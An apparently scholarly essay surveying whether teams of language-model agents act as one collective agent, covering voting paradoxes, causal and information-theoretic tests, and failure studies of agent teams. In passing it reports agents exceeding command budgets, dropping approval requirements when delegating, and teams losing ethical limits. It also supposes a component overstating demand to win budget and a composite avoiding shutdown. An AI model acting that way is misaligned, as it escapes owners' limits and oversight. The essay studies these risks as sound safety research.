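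Adding a judge gives one component the final word. If the judge answers all the linked questions together, the composite is as consistent as the judge. If the judge rules on each question separately, without a record of its previous rulings, the composite is no better protected against inconsistency than a panel that votes. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a design that keeps more of the necessary information. When the system has to force a decision because its agents haven't agreed, it also produces a minority report and a list of conditions for reopening the question.

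An orchestrator with a shared memory can come closest to what List and Pettit have in mind, if it checks new judgments against old ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes BeliefBank, a system that does something similar for a single model. It stores the model's answers, uses a logic solver to reverse those that clash badly with the rest, and gives the corrected answers back to the model as context for later questions. This made the model's answers more consistent and more accurate.

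For the release panel, such a memory would hold the answers yes, yes and no. Reversing any one of them would remove the contradiction, but each has two votes, so the vote count cannot settle which to reverse. If the orchestrator decides alone, the composite is closer to a single agent with advisers than to a group agent. If it reports the contradiction to the models and lets them vote on a revision, the composite has the kind of feedback that List and Pettit describe. A shared memory that only stores messages provides neither a decision nor this feedback.

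### Evidence from committees of models

No one appears to have directly tested whether a committee of language models gives logically consistent answers to linked questions, though existing studies test related parts of the argument. The experiment would be simple. Researchers could give each model different evidence about an update, ask all three questions, and count how often the committee contradicts itself when no member does.

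Several studies found that groups of models reach judgments their members would not reach alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction between models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects don't increase steadily with the number of models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas and found that groups were more willing than single models to accept harm to some people for the greater benefit of others. The same shift occurs when people deliberate together.

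*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) ran 600 debates between models about how to share scarce medical care. Each agent challenged the other's plan over the care it withheld, such as nursing or intensive care, and they arrived at a joint plan that neither would have produced alone. The paper presents this as a way around Kenneth Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of combining people's rankings into one. But a compromise on one question doesn't show that the pair would stick to it on a related question. These studies support the claim that a composite's judgments can differ from those of its parts, but not the stronger claim that it corrects its own contradictions.

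Voting can also remove a warning that the composite would need in order to correct itself. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three model judges assessed claims with mixed evidence. On one dataset, the panels wrongly chose a side in 88.7% of these cases, compared with 84.0% for a single judge, though a second dataset showed no such effect. All three judges shared most of the errors. But when the judges had more specific labels for mixed evidence, almost half of the remaining errors were cases in which two judges outvoted one that had flagged the conflict.

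### Copies and components without a stake

The discursive dilemma arises only when members doubt different premises. Copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence will often doubt the same premise, and then the majority's judgments are as consistent as each copy's. The late-2026 models that Graham and colleagues questioned rarely contradicted themselves on clear questions, so committees of copies should seldom split on such questions. Splits become more likely if the copies have different evidence, for example if one reads the test logs and another the list of risks.

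Committees of different models are less diverse than they look. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if voters are right more often than not and make independent errors, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each model is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote among three models is right about 90% of the time, and among nine about 98%. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

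*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. How often models share errors depends on the subject, though. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that whole panels almost never agreed on the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, but did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions. Shared errors can make a committee look coherent while giving little assurance that it is right. A composite built from similar models may reach consistent judgments without any of the mechanisms of a group agent.

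The analogy with human groups is even weaker for motives. Employees care whether they lose a pay rise, so they have reason to vote strategically and to object when the group contradicts itself. Copies trained on one shared reward have little reason to mislead one another, so Moen's objection mostly doesn't apply to them. It could apply to components with separate metrics. For example, the shop's advertisement buyer might learn to overstate demand if the orchestrator then gave it a larger budget.

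Pettit's argument that groups come under pressure to be consistent also assumes that members and outsiders can withdraw their support. A component usually can't leave a composite, and its objections may have no effect, as when the consulting teams stopped writing to colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The pressure must instead come from training or an owner. An owner will pay to remove contradictions that lose money, as the kettle routine does, but may never learn of one that costs nothing. If the software company sees only the final decision, it won't know that premise voting led it to release an update that two of its three models would have rejected.

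## How to test whether a composite acts as one agent

Ascribing a goal to a composite means making a prediction that can be wrong. The outsider who thought the household-goods shop was locking in printer customers expected it to sell cheap coffee machines and expensive pods. But a correct prediction is weak evidence of a goal if the system would have done the same thing under any circumstances. Researchers therefore change the system's circumstances and observe whether its behavior changes as the goal would require.

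*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

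The answer depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, it would still turn the heater on when the room got cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Similarly, by Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained AI model whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. The shop, too, might pass the test only if the tester counts its owner as one of the parts.

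### One chooser in place of several

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this idea to groups. They start with a detailed model of every component, including how each one's rule for choosing responds to changes elsewhere. They then build a simpler model, in which a single chooser with one utility function replaces the components, and define a translation from the detailed model to the simpler one.

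The test is to change something in the detailed model, let the components settle into new behavior, and translate the result. The tester then makes the corresponding change in the simple model and works out what its single chooser does. The two results should match:

P(translated outcome | change in the detailed model) = P(outcome | translated change in the simple model)

If this holds for every change the translation covers, the simple model is a valid *causal abstraction* of the detailed one. If its single chooser is also rational, the group counts as a collective agent. Unlike the philosophical accounts of group agents, this definition doesn't require a procedure for correcting contradictions.

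The main example is the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning in which neither of the two components maximizes the reward. A critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it scores no better when the reward is high than when it is low. The actor is scored on the critic's prediction, whatever the real reward turns out to be.

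Suppose the shop uses this method to choose each day between sending a newsletter and offering a discount. Let s(a) be the probability that action a makes the shop busy. An accurate critic's prediction of the chance of a profit is then

q(a) = s(a) × P(profit if busy) + (1 − s(a)) × P(profit if quiet)

The newsletter makes the shop busy 20% of the time and the discount 70%. If 90% of busy days and 10% of quiet days are profitable, the critic predicts a 26% chance of profit for the newsletter and 66% for the discount, so the actor offers the discount. Then delivery costs rise until only 5% of busy days are profitable. The predictions fall to 9% and 6.5%, and the actor switches to the newsletter. A single agent that cared only about profit would calculate the same chances and make the same switch.

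Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all such probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested this single-agent view but did not argue for it. The result matters for safety because an auditor who checked the components separately could miss that the pair influences how busy the shop is. A standard analysis of incentives suggests that neither part has a reason to exert that influence.

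The proof assumes that the critic's predictions stay accurate after every change. If the owner had stopped training the critic before delivery costs rose, the actor would still be offering the discount, and the single-agent model would make the wrong prediction.

A shared goal is also not enough to pass the test. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single chooser would pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because either one would lose by switching alone. The pair fails because the detailed model has two stable outcomes while the simple one has only one. It passes if each agent assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt. This qualifies the critics' case for integration, since components trained on one reward may not act as one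 agent unless they also anticipate one another.

### Countries as agents

Real groups will rarely match a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely one fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

u = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers lowered citizens' taste for pollution, a, by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

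The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in national ones, then tested the predictions on 500 new cases. They compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its level before any change in preferences.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the no-change forecast | Difference |
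|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The model fits well here, as expected, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form. Each country is therefore an agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median vote is better evidence because the model was not guaranteed to fit.

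Under random dictatorship, each country picks one citizen at random to decide alone. Every dictator is perfectly coherent, but the next may have different preferences, so no stable national preferences predict the outcome. Some of the prediction error is unavoidable chance, since even the no-change forecast does almost four times worse than it does under the other rules.

The no-change forecast is also easy to beat. A network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well. The simulation therefore shows that the single-agent model can fit some groups closely, but not that it predicts them better than a model without agents.

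### Goals that fit any behavior

Drexler's example of an agent that values all outcomes equally is also a problem for the causal test, because a constant utility function fits any behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that, given the same information, behaves differently under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. This excludes the rock but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that responded erratically to its surroundings would also meet the condition, and a constant utility function would still fit it.

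A graded measure for single systems does better here. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A constant utility function scores zero because it predicts choices no better than chance. The tester must also define the goal over something other than the system's own actions, since otherwise any predictable system could get the top score.

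To calculate the score, the tester must be able to try out other ways of choosing in the same environment, not just watch the system. The calculation may also be infeasible for large problems, and a low score may mean only that the tester picked the wrong variables. Behavioral tests in general have another problem with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can identify an agent's goal if, among other things, the agent pursues it optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, which language-model agents are unlikely to do.

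It may be easier to rule out collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if each of its parts follows a fixed rule regardless of changes in the mechanisms around it. Given the same information, such parts act the same way whatever has changed elsewhere, and so would a single decision-maker that represented them. A non-trivial agent, however, must sometimes act differently. The proof also requires that the components can bring about every setting of the simple model, and that the translation doesn't merge different pieces of information that the group acts on.

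Three programs that vote on prices from fixed tables would meet the main condition. Language models are a harder case because, although their parameters usually stay fixed while they work, they can read about a change and respond to it. Whether the result covers them depends on whether the tester treats that text as information fed into a fixed rule or as something that alters the rule. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could give assurance that AI models set to debate each other for safety reasons aren't colluding. Giving that assurance will be difficult until this question is settled, because debaters have to respond to each other.

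### Information that no part has alone

The causal test requires knowing what each component would do if circumstances changed. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead works from a record of what the components did. The method looks for *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. If two people each toss a coin, neither result by itself helps anyone guess whether the coins match, but the two results together settle it. For two parts, the information about a target divides into four amounts:

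total = redundant + unique to part 1 + unique to part 2 + synergy

Redundant information is available from either part alone. In Riedl's tests, the target is what the agents, or the group as a whole, will do next.

Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game in which each agent named a whole number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the group's size. If the target is 100 and all ten guess 12, the total is 120. If all ten then drop to 8, the total is 80, and it can swing back and forth indefinitely. The group does better if some agents keep their guesses while others change theirs.

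Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Synergy appeared in all three conditions. Personas gave the agents lasting differences, such as a habit of guessing low, but only adding the instruction produced stable coordination around the target. A short instruction can therefore change how much a composite behaves as a unit.

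Even so, success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl concludes that effective groups need a shared direction as well as complementary roles. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy, while a small Llama model mostly failed to stop the swings.

The evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the test that predicts the whole group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The method therefore can't yet show whether a particular composite acts as one agent.

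A composite can also be unified without synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. A hundred copies pursuing one goal in step would have no synergy, but they might be the most dangerous kind of composite.

The opposite error is also possible, as the shop's kettle routine shows. Whether the shop is advertising kettles determines their next price, and their current price determines whether the shop advertises them next. Each fact provides one bit of information about the shop's next state, and together they provide two. Both redundancy measures Riedl used count one of these bits as redundant, so they give one bit of synergy for a routine that loses $100 a round. A measure that distinguished information about the next price from information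 about the next advertising decision would give zero synergy.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which measure to use or what to count as a part, target or timescale. The full calculation also becomes intractable for six or more variables. Riedl's main measure of synergy is therefore calculated for pairs of agents, so it can miss patterns that involve three or more.

### Biases that depend on group size

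A simpler test compares what a group does with what its members would do alone. Flint et al. did this with a game in which two agents, drawn at random from a population, each chose one of two words. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their instructions didn't mention a wider population. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to run the game.

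The experiments used four models and 11 pairs of words. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its populations settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes, and in 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% at the next three. A Llama model initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more leaned toward "gay". A few chance early matches could decide the outcome in a small population. These chance effects averaged out as populations grew, and the models' responses to past encounters pushed the population toward one word. Past a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as low as two for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another.

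A developer who tests a team of five agents therefore can't assume that a team of 50 will behave the same way. But a population's bias toward one word doesn't by itself show that it has a goal. Agreeing on either word earned the same number of points throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a population would switch if the other word earned more points. A population that didn't switch would be more like the rock than the firm.

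### Harmless and dangerous aims

None of these tests separates a harmless shared aim from a dangerous one. A team that proves theorems and a team that hides evidence of fraud could fit a single-agent model equally well and have equal synergy. Whether a shared aim is dangerous depends on what the goal is, how far into the future it extends, and what the group would do to protect it.

Short tests are especially poor at showing how far ahead a goal extends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it will look at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. They conclude that a tester doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead, because an agent with a goal for next week must also seem to have one for tomorrow. But evidence of a goal for tomorrow doesn't show whether the goal ends there. A shop trained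 on one day's profit and a shop trained on a year's profit could look alike in a test that lasts a day.

A tester could adapt the causal test to check for danger directly. In some trials, shutting down the composite would end its work, and in others a replacement would finish it. If the composite avoided shutdown only when its work would otherwise stop, a good explanation would be that it has a goal that extends past the shutdown. But a composite that failed every test of collective agency could still do harm, as the pricing agents and the news team did.

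### Tests on deployed systems

No one appears to have applied any of these tests of collective agency to a deployed composite. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application, and Riedl and Flint et al. studied artificial games.

The closest attempt at such a test took place on MoltBook, a social media platform with more than two million AI agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users but posted prepared tasks. Of 2,158 very hard exam questions, 98.4% received no comments, and discussions reached the right answer to only 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. When posts asked agents only to continue a count, 35 of 50 got no reply. On simple arithmetic problems that required combining information from several users, 11 of the agents'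 12 attempts were correct, but they ignored 93 of the 103 problems.

This is evidence against close coordination on MoltBook in early 2026, because agents that mostly ignore one another have little chance to act as one. It is weaker evidence about teams with an orchestrator, which has to read its helpers' work. The study also measured collective intelligence rather than agency, and a group can be bad at exam questions while pursuing a single goal. Its method is still useful because planting prepared posts intervenes in a live system, as the causal test requires.

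## What the failures and successes of multi-agent language-model systems show

Researchers have not yet applied those tests to deployed composites, so the most direct evidence of how well a composite holds a goal is the ordinary work of agent teams. A team holds its goal weakly if its members forget what the user asked for or undo one another's work. But a team can also fail because the task is too hard or because it lacks a fact it needs, and such failures are little evidence about its goals.

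### A catalog of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven systems for running agent teams. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmers and testers. Human experts first read 150 traces, described what had gone wrong, and revised their categories until they agreed on how to apply them. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled the whole collection.

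The researchers identified 14 failure modes and sorted them into three groups. One group, faults in the system's design, made up 44.2% of the failures. These faults include ignoring the task's requirements, repeating finished steps and not noticing that the job is done. For example, the researchers asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed word list, but the program it wrote used one.

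Another 32.3% were what Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment. In one case, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on to its supervisor, whose attempts to log in kept failing. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result. A chess program passed review because its code compiled, although the game didn't work properly.

Much of the "misalignment" group consists of trouble with tools and message formats, so the 32.3% is not the share of failures in which components pursued different goals. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined 242 traces with this label and found only 39 in which they could clearly isolate an agent that had failed to account for what a partner knew, believed or intended. They had already set aside 258 others in which the "partner" was just a program that ran code.

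Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev without changing its underlying model. Better role instructions raised the share of programming tasks ChatDev solved by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign that checked the program against the overall task raised it by 15.6. Neither change removed the failures, and the researchers doubt that better models alone would, because organizations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured.

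### Whether stronger models changed the pattern

Those traces came from models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are far behind the models of late 2026. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had documents that the others couldn't see. No agent could finish the task alone.

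The lead agents often contacted nobody unless their instructions mentioned that another agent held a missing document. In an antitrust case, the lead reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but an agent it had never contacted had the file. Leads also routinely submitted their work before the others had replied, more often in larger teams. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

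Shekkizhar and colleagues list 20 failure modes, and the one most relevant to goals occurs when agents delegate. An agent that passes on a task may drop, narrow or widen the limits on it, such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval. The next agent then receives the task without part of the user's goal. These results may exaggerate how badly an ordinary team would do, because agents with separate employers have less reason to cooperate than the components of one composite. However, many of the scenarios, such as joint legal work, gave all the agents the same interests.

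*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also found poor checking when it applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to investigations by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. For all three models, the error that most clearly distinguished failed attempts from successful ones was approving a wrong result. Gemini did this in 66% of failed attempts and 14% of successful ones.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among mostly small open-weight models and found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of them. A high rate is to be expected among failed debates, because a debate that recovered from all its mistakes would not have ended in a wrong answer.

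Reasoning errors were equally common in the failed debates and in 500 successful ones, at 35%, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained some kind of error. But the agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Using seven agents instead of three didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

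Agents built on stronger models attempt much harder work, but they still accept one another's claims too easily and finish too early. Nobody seems to have rerun Cemri and colleagues' original tasks on current models, so how much the rate of these failures has fallen is unknown.

### A limit that no agent owns

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. Each agent may act sensibly on what it sees, but their combined actions may still break a rule that applies to the whole team, because no agent is responsible for it.

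Heng tested this on a task for a planner, an executor and a verifier, all running on the model GPT-6 Sol. Each team could run 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four out of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the surrounding software kept the count and blocked the 21st command, every team stopped at exactly 20.

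Enforcement did not make the teams worse at the task, as they scored 0.874 on average, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Fixed shares, with 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier, also prevented overspending in all five runs. So did using a single agent with a matched budget, though Heng doesn't treat the single-agent comparison as a test of cause. Five runs are too few to estimate how often teams overspend, but a difference between five out of five and none is unlikely to be chance.

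The household-goods shop could have the same problem. If the price setter and the advertisement buyer share a $500 promotions budget and each plans to spend $300, their combined plans exceed the budget by $100, although either plan alone would fit. A ledger that rejects the second payment would prevent the overspending, as would giving each component its own $250.

Heng's teams kept working on their task throughout, so they had a system-level goal. But they were too disorganized to stay within their budget, much as the teams in Shen and colleagues' experiments lost their ethical limits. When disorganization has this effect, it does not make a team safer for its owner.

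### Facts that no agent can see

Heng's main theorem is that a decision-maker can be sure of acting correctly only if some single action is right in all the situations that look the same to it. It follows that agents who only talk among themselves cannot recover a fact that none of them can see.

Suppose a shop's components have data on sales, prices and advertisements, but no access to the owner's private email, where any notice of a kettle recall would be. The shop must stop selling the kettle if it has been recalled, and should carry on otherwise. The components' data are the same in both cases, so their first messages, which depend only on those data, are the same too. Each later round depends only on the data and earlier messages, so it is also the same. However long the components deliberate, they reach the same decision whether or not there is a recall, so they must be wrong in one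 of the two cases.

If *k* situations look alike and each requires a different action, no strategy, even one that chooses at random, can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*.

In the matching experiment, GPT-6 Sol read a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when the whole log was visible. When Heng hid the last entry, which could have been any of three operations, the model solved between 12 and 17, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a vote among five attempts made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

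The theorem applies equally to unified and composite agents, so it doesn't show that distributed systems are less coherent. These failures don't show that the goal was weak either, since the model succeeded as soon as it had the missing fact. The budget experiment is different because the agents could see the count and still overspent.

Dividing the work did cause contradictions in another of Heng's experiments, in which agents matched equivalent terms across several vocabularies for describing academic conferences. An agent that saw all the proposed matches left no contradictions in 40 tasks. When each agent saw only two vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a hidden contradiction, in which a chain of matches made two different terms from one vocabulary equivalent.

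Checking each pair of vocabularies detected none of these conflicts, because each pair was consistent by itself. Checking the whole network removed all nine but slightly reduced accuracy. As in the discursive dilemma, consistent parts formed an inconsistent whole, and only checking the whole could detect the inconsistency.

Heng argues that an orchestrator cannot replace such a procedure because it too acts on a partial view. However, an orchestrator can serve the same purpose if it actually holds the shared information and the other agents reconcile their work only with it.

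### Single agents and teams with equal resources

A team can outperform a single agent simply because it does more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this advantage by giving both the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

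On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and single agents scored 34.9%. On Minecraft planning tasks, single agents scored 56.8% and teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%.

The financial work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to make one item: it looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

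The four kinds of team also differed in how errors spread.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns | Error growth in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs merged without checking | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate, no orchestrator | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

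The figure of 17 for unchecked teams in the last column is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that these teams make 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues measured errors by failed tasks, they put the growth at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The table's success rates imply even less. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, and the other teams failed about as often as single agents. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error growth by itself did not significantly predict performance.

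The results on contradictions are more relevant to coherence. Kim and colleagues counted how often agents asserted and denied the same thing or drew conclusions that violated their own premises. The baseline rate was between 12.3% and 18.7%, compared with 11.5% in teams that debated and 9.1% in teams with an orchestrator. By this measure, some teams were more coherent than a single agent with the same budget.

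An orchestrator can also make matters worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error through a team in the way epidemiologists model a disease:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) records how far each agent has adopted the error by round t, β is the strength with which the error passes along a connection, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, A records which agents are connected, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged. The error spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how densely the team is connected. If four agents all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 3. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the error is multiplied by 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.1 each round. If better checking halves β, the factor falls to 0.95 and the error dies out.

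In these experiments, errors saturated quickly in teams built around a central agent and built up more slowly in decentralized ones, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' result. The two results could both hold if the effect depends on what the central agent does. Everything passes through that agent, so it can either spread an error to the whole team or stop it. In Kim and colleagues' systems, the central agent cross-checked the other agents' work before combining it.

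Teams also had little advantage over single agents in other comparisons at equal cost. Ishfaq and Melo conclude from earlier studies that the simpler system generally performs better. Heng reanalyzed published results from six models and found that teams passed 36.0% of tasks, while single agents with the full instructions passed 31.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding was that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this continues to hold, better models will make many composites pointless, and developers will replace them with one agent. Coordination overhead would then have led to the simplest form of integration, without any merging of goals. But the threshold may not hold for teams trained to work together, since Zarov and colleagues' organization kept part of its advantage over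 a single agent even when that agent could write as much text.

### Two computer-checked proofs

A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny compared with what teams now use on large projects. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days and about six billion tokens of output writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. (Martin's team of 1,000 agents, described in November, needed little more than a day.)

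The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab, a Columbia University lab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could look at the tree to see which statements still needed proof, choose one, and search for earlier results to reuse. It didn't have to remember the project, which helped because agents' memories degrade over long work.

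People gave the agents little direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities, such as that a particular construction "sounds high priority". The agents did much of the supervision themselves. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent abandoned its planned route after another pointed out a mistake. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a result rated in the project as months of work.

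Two features of the job made it easier to keep the agents' work coherent. Lean rejected every invalid proof, so a logical error could waste an agent's time but couldn't enter the finished result. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, by contrast, nothing tested one agent's claims before another relied on them. The agents also had a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said the result reveals nothing about mathematics itself.

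Prove2Me also supported a much smaller project, in which researchers at Anthropic ran agents on three personal Claude subscriptions and had them collaborate entirely through the platform. In three days, the agents formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic expects that consumer subscriptions will be enough to formalize other major results if the agents have the right supporting software.

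### Weak goals or engineering faults

Skeptics of the classic argument can read this record as evidence that composites hold goals weakly. Teams of capable models forget limits, alter instructions as they pass them on and submit work before the evidence arrives. Where a team did keep to its goal for days, it relied heavily on two things outside the models, the tree of statements and Lean. Without the tree, the agents lost track of the task. A composite pursuing a harmful aim would presumably need similar support, and few harmful aims have a published plan and an automatic test of every step.

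Critics can reply that most of these are engineering faults, which developers have an incentive to remove. Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev without using a better model, and Heng ended the overspending with a counter that could block further spending. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests, from a few case studies, that developers can predict from a team's design which failures it is likely to have. In one case, agents working in sequence produced a confident estimate because none had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. A developer who foresees such a fault can usually add the missing check.

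The Fermat project is the best evidence for the critics, because a change of platform turned a team that had fallen apart into one that pursued a single aim for 11 days. The project wasn't a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed between attempts. But Anthropic attributes the difference to the platform, and this fits Heng's finding that teams need something to keep track of what concerns the whole team.

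The engineering reading is stronger for tasks with a clear aim and a reliable check, because weak goals would poorly explain failures that disappear when somebody adds a ledger or a shared plan. The skeptics' reading is more plausible where success is hard to check, such as in legal work or open-ended research. It also matters how many harmful aims are easy to check and how many are hard. No tool checks whether a regulator has been deceived as reliably as Lean checks a proof, but profit is about as easy to count as proved theorems, so an owner could use a ledger of profits to hold a team of agents to that aim very effectively.

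The repairs do not necessarily produce the kind of unity in the classic argument. Heng's counter made the team coherent about its budget without giving any agent a new goal, and it contains no planner that could extend the goal to anything else. The tree of statements was closer to a unified goal, since it had the final theorem at the top and guided what every agent did next. But that goal was limited to one theorem, and the tree gave the agents nothing more to pursue once Lean had accepted the proof.

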